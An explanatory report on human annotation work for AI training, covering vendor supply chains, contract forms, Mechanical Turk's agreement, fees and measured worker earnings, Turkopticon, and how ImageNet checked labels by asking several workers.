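# Gig work in AI training data: how annotation contracts work, and why platforms struggled to verify that a human did the task

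## How human annotation work is bought, paid for and checked

Data annotation is human work that produces or judges data for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An annotator may outline the pedestrians in a street photograph, type out a recorded conversation or choose the better of two chatbot answers. The companies that build AI models rarely employ annotators directly. They buy the work through online marketplaces, outsourcing firms and contractor platforms. Annotators often work from home, in another country, under contracts that pay only for accepted work. A buyer who knows a worker only as an account has to decide what to pay for and how to check that the work is genuine.

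### What annotators produce

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a paper on annotation workshops, describes the procedure that most annotation follows. A small group of researchers or engineers defines a task and writes the categories that will count as "ground truth". Many workers, each working alone, then apply those categories to the data.

Image labels are the simplest product. A worker names the objects in a photograph or marks the edge of a tumour in a medical scan, two of the examples in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026). During training, the developer's software adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The developer also holds back some labelled images to test the model on pictures it was not trained on. Speech recognition models are trained and tested in the same way, using recordings and their transcriptions.

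Annotators come in after a language model has learned from huge quantities of unlabelled text. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the US advocacy group TechEquity, describes two kinds of work at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply preference labels by judging which of two or more answers is better. Developers usually train a separate model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that model scores highly. Search engines use similar judgements. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google results for the vendor TELUS, told the union that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows a rater both sets of results side by side.

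A rubric is a checklist of criteria for scoring an answer, and writing one can require professional training. Mercor, a platform that recruits professionals for AI projects, asks in its job advertisement *Contract Lawyer* for US-based lawyers to draft realistic commercial contracts, mark them up as a senior lawyer would, and write the objective criteria for judging an AI system's review of a contract. A developer can then use the checklist to score any number of model answers on the same basis, either to test a finished model or to reward good answers during training.

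### From developer to worker

The shortest supply chain consists of an AI developer, a vendor that sells annotation, and the workers the vendor hires or contracts. *SAM 3* (2025) describes this arrangement for Meta's image model of the same name. Meta's research team provided the annotation software, checked the work of the annotators and the vendor's quality staff, and met the vendor weekly to review the guidelines and common mistakes. It also used a shared spreadsheet to answer questions about unusual cases. The vendor passed feedback on to individual annotators and set their hourly wage.

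Annotation work often passes through several companies before it reaches a worker. Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which suspect that this makes the firms bid against one another on labour costs. One rater employed by the staffing firm Digitive said they got none of the holiday pay, sick time or days off that GlobalLogic's own employees receive for work on the same client's products.

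Outsiders cannot get a full list of which annotation companies supply which technology companies. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models. In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational corporations, published its attempt to reconstruct the list. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* identifies at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, although much of the work is done in poorer countries.

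Silva worked only from public material, such as media reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications, and calls the mapping "likely incomplete", so the total is best read as a minimum. Some of the links are also uncertain. Scale AI, a large US vendor, did not confirm a relationship with Amazon when SOMO asked about it. The number of suppliers also does not measure the volume of work, since a vendor with one small contract counts the same as one with thousands of workers on a project.

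Silva found cases in which a single client provided between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. The large technology companies use several vendors at once and can move work between them. Google, for example, ended its contract with Appen in 2024. A vendor that relies heavily on one such client has little room to refuse a lower price, and wages are one of the few costs it can cut.

In October 2026, the Brown undergraduate Cunyan Ma released another map of the same chain. It links 13 labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and to 31 countries with data work sites, Brown University reported. Ma used the locations of the companies' delivery centres to estimate where workers are, so the map largely leaves out people who annotate from home. She does not present it as comprehensive.

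### Three forms of contract

Workers have three main types of arrangement with whoever pays them. These differ in who sets the price, who may reject finished work, and who bears the cost of idle time, which includes waiting for tasks, searching for them and preparing for projects that never start.

On a marketplace, the requester (the person or organisation that posts the tasks) sets a price for each task, and workers choose whether to do it at that price. Workers earn a piece rate, which is a fixed payment for each task the requester accepts, however long it took. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was among the first large marketplaces to work this way. Under its *Participation Agreement*, a requester could reject work "for good cause", which cancelled the payment and left the worker unpaid for the time spent. Amazon was not a party to the transaction.

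Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates working conditions, surveyed 776 workers on 16 online platforms for its Cloudwork Ratings, and 31.2% said they had experienced non-payment. This figure is not a reliable rate for annotation work, because several of the platforms sell translation or design rather than AI data and Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker in Michigan, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers also spent a lot of unpaid time looking for good tasks, which vanished quickly. Workers left their computers on overnight and started at 3 am if a well-paid task appeared.

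An outsourcing firm hires staff, agrees a price with the client and separately decides what to pay its employees. Sama, which has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month (about $238) in August 2025, according to Fairwork (2025). If a client or supervisor rejects work, the employee corrects it and, in principle, still draws a salary. But Sama's workers told Fairwork that corrections and compulsory meetings could fall outside their paid hours. Sama changed its overtime policy to count that time after Fairwork raised the matter.

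Sama hires workers on fixed-term contracts that match the length of the client's project. Workers are paid for slack hours during a contract, but when a project ends they may go onto what they call the bench, where they wait without wages or benefits for a renewal that may not come. Fairwork learned this by interviewing 32 workers, whom it found through unions, other organisations and a public call because Sama did not grant access to its sites. The interviews are good evidence that benching happens, but they don't show how many people it affects.

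Contractor platforms recruit people for a particular project as independent contractors. The law treats an independent contractor as a separate business, usually without a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. The platform states the rate. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, pays by the hour or by the task, and its rates vary with expertise, project and location. Mercor mostly uses hourly contracts and pays for the hours a contractor logs whatever the quality of the work, though a contractor who does poor work may not get later projects. It deducts time when its tracking software shows an idle screen, unrelated activity or the use of AI tools on tasks where they are banned. Mercor also offers contracts for a fixed set of deliverables, which put far more risk on the worker. It pays only once every item is approved, and the contract can end without notice if the customer changes its plans.

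| Contract form | Who sets the price | Who may refuse the work | Who bears idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace paying a piece rate (Mechanical Turk) | The requester, task by task | The requester; the worker loses the pay | The worker |
| Outsourcing firm with employees (Sama) | Client and firm agree a contract price; the firm sets wages | The client or a supervisor; the worker corrects it on salary | The firm during a contract, the worker between contracts |
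| Platform with project contractors (Mercor, Outlier) | The platform, by the hour or by the task | The platform or its client; hourly pay usually stands, while pay by task or deliverable depends on acceptance | Mostly the worker |

These forms are better for classifying contracts than companies. Silva classes both TELUS Digital and Appen as outsourcing firms. But TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, an advertisement for a search rating job, offers independent contractor status and an estimated $14 an hour, with pay depending on tasks completed and whether the project has tasks available. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Appen alongside Clickworker and Microworkers as a platform where people find small tasks as independent "work providers". It reports that most data workers find work this way rather than through a company that recruits them.

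Quoted hourly rates leave out much of the difference between contract work and employment. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The independent contractors had a median rate of $20.50 an hour, almost the same as the $21 of full-time employees. But 56% of the contractors received no pay for training time, against 10% of the full-time employees. Across the whole sample, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when there were none. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have drawn in people with grievances and skewed the percentages. Individual accounts describe similar problems. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a remote worker called John lost two hours preparing for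 a project that never happened.

A better measure is the effective hourly wage, which is the money received divided by all the time spent, including searching, training, and rejected or abandoned tasks. In the American survey, median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, so a worker at both medians would earn $435 a week. About a quarter of respondents also spent at least eight unpaid hours a week waiting. Eight such hours would bring this worker's week to 37 hours and lower the effective wage to $11.76.

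### Identity, care and authorship

Checking annotation means finding out whether the account holder is who they claim to be, whether someone did the work with care, and whether a person did it rather than a program. Mechanical Turk's agreement had a clause on each of these points. Workers could not let anyone else use their account, had to perform tasks competently, and could not substitute robots or scripts for their own intelligence. It is much harder to find out whether a worker kept to these clauses than to get the worker to accept them, because a submission can satisfy any two of the conditions and fail the third.

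Suppose a developer hires a registered nurse to write answers to patients' questions. If she rushes, the developer gets human work from the right person, but it isn't careful. If her brother logs into her account and spends an hour on each answer, the developer gets careful human work from someone who is not a nurse. If she logs in herself, pastes the questions into a chatbot, reads the replies closely and corrects the mistakes, the answers may be excellent, but a program wrote them.

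A check aimed at one of these failures will often miss the others. Checking the nurse's licence at registration does not show who is doing the tasks a month later. Test questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the rest, can expose a nurse who is rushing, but a capable chatbot may pass them easily. TELUS Digital allows only one participant per household in its rating programme, which makes duplicate accounts riskier but does not affect how anyone rates a page.

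Pay terms can push workers to hand tasks to a program. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people in Brazil who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They received about $0.10 per post and had to assess 40 posts an hour, often on complicated political subjects and without adequate training. Under this pressure, workers often used ChatGPT to classify the posts. Dias, a Brazilian journalist, learned of this by contacting workers and joining their online groups, but does not say how many did it. Appen and Meta declined to answer her questions about how the work was organised.

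How much it matters that a program did the work depends on what the buyer wanted. If the buyer wanted a correct label, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, a right answer from software is as useful as one from a person. The buyer may have overpaid, and workers who use the same program may repeat its errors, but the buyer can still measure accuracy against known answers. The same is true of most transcription.

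A preference label has no answer key, and it is valuable because a person actually preferred that answer. If a chatbot made the choice, the developer records the chatbot's output as a human preference and trains the next model towards it. A lawyer's rubric similarly loses its value if a chatbot wrote it, because the developer was paying for knowledge that its model might lack. The Brazilian fact-checking falls somewhere between these tasks and those with known answers. Many of the posts were objectively true or false, but the buyer did not know which, so it had no answer to compare with ChatGPT's.

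## Mechanical Turk: the contract, the fee and what workers earned

Amazon Mechanical Turk grew out of Amazon's trouble with duplicate product pages. Tens of thousands of them were appearing around 2000 as the company expanded beyond books. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, Amazon's engineers tried to write software to remove the duplicates and gave up, although people could do the job easily. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, patented a system that split such jobs into small pieces and sent them to people over the internet. One worker might get 100 product pages for can openers and pick out the ones that described the same item.

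Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, decided to sell the same service to other companies, and the public marketplace opened in 2005. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Businesses and researchers used the site to find people to transcribe recordings, caption images and label training data for machine learning. Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026.

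### One task from posting to payment

A company might offer $0.50 to have someone type out the items on a photographed shop receipt. The company chose the reward, wrote the instructions and set a time limit. It deposited the reward and Amazon's fee in advance, unless Amazon had agreed to invoice it later. It could restrict the task to workers in one country, or to workers with a high approval rate, the share of their earlier submissions that requesters had accepted.

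The task then appeared in a list with a short description, the reward, the time limit and the requester's name. A worker could preview the task before accepting it, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the task became available to other workers. A worker who found the photograph unreadable could return the task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, returning a task did not affect a worker's rating. The worker was not paid for returned tasks.

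After the worker submitted the text, the company had 30 days to approve or reject it. If it did neither, the system approved the task automatically, as Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) explained when the site closed. A worker could therefore spend four minutes on a task and wait a month for the 50 cents. New workers also had to wait at least ten days after their first submission to withdraw any money. Workers in the United States chose between a bank transfer and an Amazon gift card. Workers elsewhere received gift cards, though only some could use a US bank account instead.

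If the company rejected the text, Amazon did not review the decision. The worker could message the company through a form, which also gave the company the worker's name and email address.

### The participation agreement

The agreement that Amazon Mechanical Turk displayed in 2026 had twelve clauses. Clause 2 described the site as "a venue" where requesters and workers dealt with each other. Amazon accepted no responsibility for screening either side, for a requester's ability to pay or for settling disputes.

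Under clause 3, requesters promised to describe their tasks accurately and not to reject work "without good cause", which the agreement did not define. The FAQs gave workers some grounds for rejection: a requester might believe that the answer was wrong, or that the worker had not completed the task correctly or had ignored the instructions. The requester alone decided whether any of these applied. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018), which reported experiments on the site, described requesters as free in practice to refuse payment for any reason or none.

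Clause 3 also made whatever a worker produced a "work made for hire". Ownership passed to the requester as soon as the worker performed the task, before any payment, so a company that rejected the receipt still kept the typed text. Benson and colleagues describe one way to exploit this. A requester posts an unpaid trial task, promises paid work to everyone who passes, collects the answers it wanted and tells every worker that they failed.

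*The Economics of Crowdsourcing* argues that Amazon assigned decision rights in a way that encouraged good work. Disputing each bad answer is impractical for a requester who pays strangers a few cents for tasks that last seconds, and workers who may lose the reward have a reason to be careful. But the agreement set no specific penalty for requesters who rejected good work, so they had much less reason to judge it carefully.

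Workers were independent contractors, so they could not claim workers' compensation if they were hurt, and they were responsible for obeying any legal limit on their working hours. Requesters promised not to engage anyone in a way that might endanger that status.

A worker with a grievance against Amazon had few options. Clause 9 capped Amazon's liability, as far as the law allowed, at the fees it had earned from that worker's tasks over the previous twelve months. With a 20% fee, someone who had earned $1,000 in that time could recover at most $200. Clause 10 sent disputes to individual arbitration or small claims court and ruled out class actions. Amazon offered to reimburse the filing fees for arbitration claims under $10,000 unless the arbitrator found them frivolous, but few people would start a formal claim over a 50-cent task. Clause 11 let Amazon close an account without notice for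 any reason.

Workers promised not to use robots or scripts in place of their own "human intelligence" or judgement, which did not clearly rule out software that only helped with a task. The agreement contained no procedure for checking whether workers kept this promise.

According to the FAQs, Amazon verified workers' identities with an automated process that usually took a few minutes, and it limited how many tasks a worker could do each day, partly to make scripts less useful. These measures could stop some false accounts and slow down a program that submitted thousands of answers, but Amazon could not tell from them whether a person had typed out a particular receipt.

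The requester therefore had to judge each submission from little more than the answer and an alphanumeric account ID. The listed grounds for rejection all concerned the quality of the work. A script that returned the correct text broke the agreement, but the requester had no obvious reason to notice.

### The fee

Requesters paid Amazon a fee on top of the worker's reward. Amazon's published price list set the basic fee at 20% of the reward and any bonus, so a task that paid the worker $0.50 cost the requester $0.60. The minimum fee was one cent, which raised the percentage on the lowest-paid tasks, and on a one-cent task Amazon received as much as the worker.

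The fee rose to 40% when a requester wanted ten or more workers to do the same task. Including the fee, nine answers to a 50-cent task cost $5.40, and ten cost $7.00. This surcharge mostly affected surveys. Requesters who had several workers label the same image to check accuracy could usually stay below ten.

Requesters could also pay to narrow the pool of workers. Restricting a task to "Masters", workers whom Amazon selected with a statistical model of their past performance, cost another 5% of the reward. Choosing workers by personal characteristics cost between $0.05 and $1.00 per person. In one of Amazon's own examples, a requester paid 300 women $1.00 each to complete a task. The workers received $300 and Amazon received $270, a basic fee of $120 plus $150 for selecting by gender.

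Until 2015 the basic fee was 10%. When Amazon announced that it would raise the fee, it told requesters that tasks for ten or more workers made up less than 0.3% of all tasks on the site, according to *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees, #mturkgate Ensues* (2015), a report from SPSP, a society of psychologists. Many academics posted such tasks, and their fee went from 10% to 40%.

The economist Horton (2015) pointed out that the fee increase hurt workers as well as requesters, and that how the two sides shared the loss depended on how strongly each responded to price. A requester with a fixed budget of $100 could pay workers about $91 under the old fee, but only about $83 at 20% and $71 at 40%. It would have to buy fewer tasks or lower the reward per task.

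### What 2,676 workers earned

Until the late 2010s, most estimates of pay on Mechanical Turk relied on what workers said they earned. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used task records from a browser plugin that workers could install to see the effective hourly pay of tasks. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plugin logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, including when each worker accepted a task and when they submitted or returned it.

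The simplest way to turn these records into hourly pay is to count the time from accepting a task to submitting it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once, so that nobody else could take them, and then did them one by one. The simple method counts some minutes more than once, which makes pay look too low. It also leaves out the time between tasks, which makes pay look too high. Hara and colleagues made two further estimates. For one, they merged overlapping tasks into a single block of time. For the other, they also joined tasks less than a minute apart and counted the gap as work.

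They reported the results per worker and per task. The per-worker figure uses one average hourly wage for each person, so someone who did ten tasks counts as much as someone who did 10,000. The per-task figure uses a separate hourly rate for each task or block of tasks, so people who did a lot of work count for much more.

| How they counted time | Per worker: median | Per worker: mean | Per task or block: median | Per task or block: mean |
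|---|---|---|---|---|
| From acceptance to submission or return | $1.77 | $3.13 | $2.54 | $5.66 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | $2.11 | $3.48 | $3.18 | $6.19 |
| Overlaps merged and short gaps included | $1.99 | $3.32 | $1.77 | $4.80 |

The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how hourly pay was calculated. Only 111 workers, or about 4%, averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Half of them had completed twelve tasks or fewer, so many had found a few good tasks rather than steady, well-paid work.

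The paper's introduction gives a median wage of $1.77 and states that it would rise to $3.18 if one ignored unpaid work. Part of that difference comes from changing the unit, from a figure per worker to a figure per block of tasks. The effect is smaller when both figures are for tasks. The median task paid $2.54 an hour, or $3.31 after removing the tasks that paid nothing, most of which workers had returned.

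The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, far more than workers earned. This is possible because the average counts each requester once, however much work it posted. If one requester posts a single one-hour task for $20 and another posts 99 one-hour tasks for $2 each, the average requester pays $11 an hour, but a worker who does all 100 tasks averages $2.18 an hour.

The real market was similarly lopsided. One requester posted 405,709 of the recorded tasks, while 3,667 requesters posted only one each. A few very high-paying requesters raised the average, and the median requester paid $4.57. These figures also exclude returned tasks, so they omit the unpaid time workers spent on them.

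Pay also varied with the type of work. Median pay was $1.24 an hour for data transcription, which had more than 300,000 tasks, and $10.30 an hour for video evaluation, which had almost 50,000. The advertised reward did not show how long a task would take, so workers could not tell from it what they would earn per hour.

Returned tasks accounted for most of the unpaid time that Hara and colleagues could measure. Workers returned 12.8% of tasks, and these took up 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours, almost a third. This share is probably too high, because some workers seem to have accepted tasks and then left their computers or done something else. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds, but the mean was more than six minutes, which suggests this happened. Hara and colleagues removed the longest 5% of submitted tasks to limit this problem but describe no such step for returned ones.

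Workers lost much less time to rejections. Requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin had recorded. A rejection could still do lasting damage, because a lower approval rate shut a worker out of other tasks. To avoid that risk, some workers may have returned tasks they could have finished, so part of the time lost to returned tasks may be due to the threat of rejection.

The sample is also limited because workers chose to install the plugin. Hara and colleagues suggest that the most experienced workers may not have been interested in it, which would make typical pay look too low. But people who install a tool for finding better-paid tasks may earn more than those who don't, which would make typical pay look too high. The plugin did not record where workers lived, so the study cannot show how many were in countries where $2 an hour was a more competitive wage. The gaps it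 counted between tasks were at most a minute long, so it missed longer searches for work. These problems make the exact median uncertain, but they would have to be very large to bring it near $7.25.

### From $7.50 to $5.34 an hour

This example shows how a worker's effective wage can fall below the advertised rate. A worker starts 100 tasks that pay $0.50 each. She submits 90 after four minutes each and abandons the other 10 after two minutes each. She also spends a minute finding each of the 100 tasks. Requesters reject 5% of her submissions, or 4.5 tasks on average.

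| What the calculation includes | Total time | Money received | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted tasks, all accepted | 360 minutes | $45.00 | $7.50 |
| Plus abandoned tasks | 380 minutes | $45.00 | $7.11 |
| Plus searching | 480 minutes | $45.00 | $5.63 |
| Minus rejected tasks | 480 minutes | $42.75 | $5.34 |

The requesters in this example offered more than the federal minimum wage, at 50 cents for four minutes of work, but the worker spent part of her eight hours on things no requester paid for. Requesters spent $51.30 in total, including Amazon's 20% fee of $8.55.

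The result depends heavily on the time lost to abandoned tasks. In the plugin records, returned tasks took about half as much time as submitted ones. If the worker lost 180 minutes to abandoned tasks instead of 20, her wage would fall from $5.34 to $4.01. Lowering the rejection rate from 5% to the 0.6% found in the plugin records would raise her wage only to $5.59.

### Two explanations for low pay

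Workers earned less than the advertised rate because some of their time was unpaid, but many advertised rates were also low. One possible reason is that requesters could not tell good workers from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, or "lemon", will offer what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers.

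Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, applied this argument to Mechanical Turk in 2010. Giberson (2011) summarises it in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*. Suppose half the workers are careful and produce work worth $10 an hour to a requester, while the other half are careless and produce work worth $2. A requester who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $6. If careful workers can earn $7 elsewhere, they leave. Only careless workers remain, and requesters will now pay at most $2.

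In *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), Ipeirotis added that requesters who stay on the site for a long time learn which workers are good but keep this knowledge to themselves. He also calculated that, on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of thirteen workers who are each right 80% of the time is about as reliable as one worker who is right 99% of the time, as long as the thirteen make their mistakes independently.

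Suppose the going rate is $1 an hour. A new requester needs thirteen ordinary workers to get reliable answers, so an hour's worth costs $13. An established requester can offer $4 to a worker it knows is 99% accurate and save about 70%. If the new requester offered $4, ordinary workers would apply too. It couldn't tell them from the excellent ones, so it would still need thirteen people and would pay $52. The excellent worker therefore earns four times the going rate, but much less than the $13 of labor she replaces, because no other requester can see how good she is.

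The evidence that low pay drives good workers away is mixed. In a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Hassairi found that higher pay attracted more productive workers and made people work harder. But Benson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which higher pay increased the amount of work and not its quality.

The plugin data from Hara and colleagues give some support to the claim that good workers could not easily prove they were good. Tasks open only to workers with some qualification paid a median of $2.63 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks open to everyone. The median was $4.14 for tasks that required a minimum number of approved submissions. A long record thus seems to have helped workers earn more, although these tasks may have been harder or different in other ways.

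The other explanation is that individual requesters have power over pay. An employer has monopsony power if it can cut wages and keep most of its workers, who would soon leave in a competitive labour market. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured this power on Mechanical Turk by estimating how much the supply of workers to a single requester responds to pay. Their estimates of this elasticity were around 0.1, meaning that a requester who raised pay by 10% would attract only about 1% more workers.

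Dube and colleagues reached this figure in two ways. They collected public listings of more than 700,000 batches of tasks and measured how long each batch stayed on the site, assuming that attractive batches disappear sooner. Comparing pay and duration directly would be misleading, because a requester may offer more for a long or dull task. They therefore trained a machine learning model to predict both the reward and the duration from a task's title, description, batch size and other details, then looked only at the differences in reward and duration that the model had not predicted. Among similar tasks, batches with a reward 10% higher than expected stayed on the site for about 0.8% less time.

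Their other evidence came from five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In three of these, the researchers first posted a simple task and asked the people who did it whether they wanted to hear about future work. They then randomly divided those who agreed into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different price, visible only to that group.

In the largest of these experiments, 357 of 600 people accepted a task for three cents and 371 of 600 accepted it for five. Pay was two-thirds higher, but acceptance was only 4% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. In the other two experiments, researchers offered people who had just finished a task a random amount to continue, and the elasticities in the full samples were 0.05 and 0.23. The three experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.06, close to the estimate from the public listings.

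A low elasticity makes low pay profitable. If an hour of work is worth p to a requester and the elasticity is e, the standard formula for the most profitable wage is p × e / (1 + e). For work worth $10 an hour, an elasticity of 4 gives a wage of $8, and an elasticity of 0.1 gives $0.91. Dube and colleagues used a more detailed version, which covers both attracting and keeping workers, and concluded that workers would receive less than 20% of the value they produced.

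Dube and colleagues calculated that last figure without observing what the work was worth to requesters, and they assumed that requesters used all their market power. Some clearly did not, since about a quarter of the requesters in the plugin data paid more than $7.25 an hour. The elasticity estimate is more reliable because experiments and public listings gave similar results.

It is less clear why workers responded so little to pay on a site with thousands of requesters. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers preferred different kinds of tasks and found tasks hard to compare. Workers could sort tasks by reward but not by hourly pay. A worker who saw one task for five cents and another for ten could not know whether the second would take three times as long, and so might reasonably ignore the difference.

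### Voluntary work and Turkopticon

Defenders of Mechanical Turk replied that the work was voluntary, and that people chose their own hours and tasks and could stop at any time. Utne Reader's *Amazon Mechanical Turk* records praise from activists, who welcomed jobs for people in poorer countries, and from economists, who saw a new way to supplement an income. In *The Condition of the Turking Class* (2010), Horton argued on economic grounds that direct access to buyers in rich countries improves the welfare of workers in poor ones. Horton and Chilton (2010), cited by Benson and colleagues, estimated that the median worker would work for as little as $1.38 an hour. By that estimate, even the low wages in the plugin data were more than many workers required.

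For many people the site was a small sideline. The median worker in the plugin data logged about six hours of work in total and earned $11.90. Some people did one task and never came back, while others worked 40 hours a week, according to *Dynamics and Governance of Crowd Work*. But *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, which draws on a political scientist's use of the site, argues that many participants needed the money for basic expenses. *Ethics and Tactics* describes a growing group of workers with incomes below $10,000 a year, some of whom relied on the site to make ends meet.

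People's choice to do this work is evidence that it was better than their alternatives. It does not show that the pay was competitive, because workers with no better option will also accept a wage that an employer has pushed down. The choice was also often poorly informed. Workers saw the reward before accepting a task, but not how long it would take or how often the requester refused to pay. Amazon let requesters screen workers by approval rate but gave workers no equivalent information about requesters.

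Lilly Irani and Six Silberman founded Turkopticon in 2009 to fill this gap. Workers used the website and browser add-on to rate requesters for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, and the ratings appeared beside each requester's name in the list of tasks. Its first hundred or so reviews came from a survey that Dolores Labs, a company friendly to the project, posted for it. By November 2013 it had 105,909 reviews of about 23,000 requesters. Turkopticon later became a base for organising workers too. In *Turkopticon*, Irani names Sherry Stanley as the first Mechanical Turk worker to become its lead organiser.

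Anyone could post a review and nobody verified it, so Benson and colleagues tested whether the ratings were informative. One research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or none. Another did the tasks without seeing the ratings and tried equally hard on all. The three groups of requesters advertised similar rewards, but the effective hourly wage was 40% higher with well-rated requesters than with badly rated ones. Well-rated requesters rejected 1.4% of the work, compared with 4.3% for unrated requesters and 7.5% for badly rated ones.

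In another experiment, Benson and colleagues created 36 requester accounts and gave good reviews on Turkopticon to 12 of them and bad reviews to another 12. The accounts took turns posting the same 20-cent task, which was to find the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Those with good reviews attracted work about twice as fast as those with bad ones. On the third day, a worker noticed the similarities between the accounts and posted on Reddit a list of the ones with fake reviews, and the researchers had to explain the experiment.

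Workers thus responded strongly to a requester's reputation, although Dube and colleagues found that they hardly responded to the reward. This makes sense if reputation predicted their earnings better than the reward did. It also means that part of the requesters' power over pay came from workers lacking information that Amazon could have supplied.

Turkopticon's ratings of requesters did not reach every worker. When Benson and colleagues asked 100 workers how they chose among unfamiliar requesters, 55 mentioned the site. When its servers failed, as they sometimes did, badly rated requesters received about as much work as before, which suggests that they already relied on workers who did not use the site. The founders told the German trade union IG Metall that they had hoped to prompt Amazon to build its own rating system. Amazon could, for example, have displayed how often each requester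 rejected work, but it did not, and its executives replied that "the community handles the problems".

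## ImageNet: checking labels by asking several workers

Requesters on Mechanical Turk knew little about the people who did their tasks, but they could give the same task to several workers and compare the answers, a method researchers call redundancy. A group at Princeton University used it to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became a standard dataset for training and testing image recognition software. Later audits found more mistakes in ImageNet than its builders had found, but most of the labels were right.

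### How workers confirmed the photographs

In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, they sent the matching words to several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and collected over 10,000 candidate photographs on average. Only about 10% of image search results at the time matched the category, so most of the work was removing the rest.

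Workers saw a set of candidate photographs and a definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and said whether each photograph contained that object. This was easy for "cat" and much harder for "Burmese cat". Six workers split three to three on one of Deng and colleagues' example photographs.

Deng and colleagues first took a random sample of photographs from each category and had at least ten workers vote on each one. From these votes they calculated, for each category, how likely a photograph was to belong in it after any combination of yes and no answers. They then collected votes on each remaining photograph until this probability passed a set threshold, so the number of votes varied by category.

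| Votes so far | Probability that it shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |

With a threshold of 95%, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat.

By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 categories. A separate group of people checked 80 randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles and found that 99.7% of the photographs were correctly labelled. Most later research used a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million photographs for training models and 50,000 "validation" photographs for testing them. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers of an annual competition that used the same 1,000 categories checked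 1,500 of its test photographs by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of these were also correct.

### What extra answers add and what they cost

The simplest way to combine answers is to take the majority. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such workers.

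Voting helps only if workers are right more often than they are wrong. If each worker is right 40% of the time, perhaps because the object looks like something more familiar, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

Each additional correct label also costs more as the requester buys more answers per photograph. If a requester pays five cents per answer plus Amazon's one-cent fee, one answer for each of 100,000 photographs costs $6,000 and gives 80,000 correct labels. Three answers each cost $18,000 and give 89,600 correct labels, so each additional one costs $1.25. Going from three answers to five costs another $12,000 and adds about 4,600 correct labels, at $2.60 each.

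A requester can save money by asking two workers first and a third only if they disagree. Two workers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of the photographs, so the average falls from 3 answers per photograph to 2.32, and the final labels stay the same. ImageNet saved money in a similar way by varying the number of votes.

*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) shows how expensive it is to ask several workers. Its research team had Mechanical Turk workers relabel ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. This cost $24,000 with one worker per photograph, and the team could not afford the $240,000 that ten would have cost. The team also had workers relabel COCO, a dataset in which they mark every type of object they can see from a list of 80, and a single worker found only 61.9% of the object types on average.

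Collecting more answers per item is not always the best use of a budget for training data. As a rule of thumb, Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, recommends labeling more examples once each if individual workers are right at least 85% of the time, and getting several answers per example if they are right only 60 to 70% of the time.

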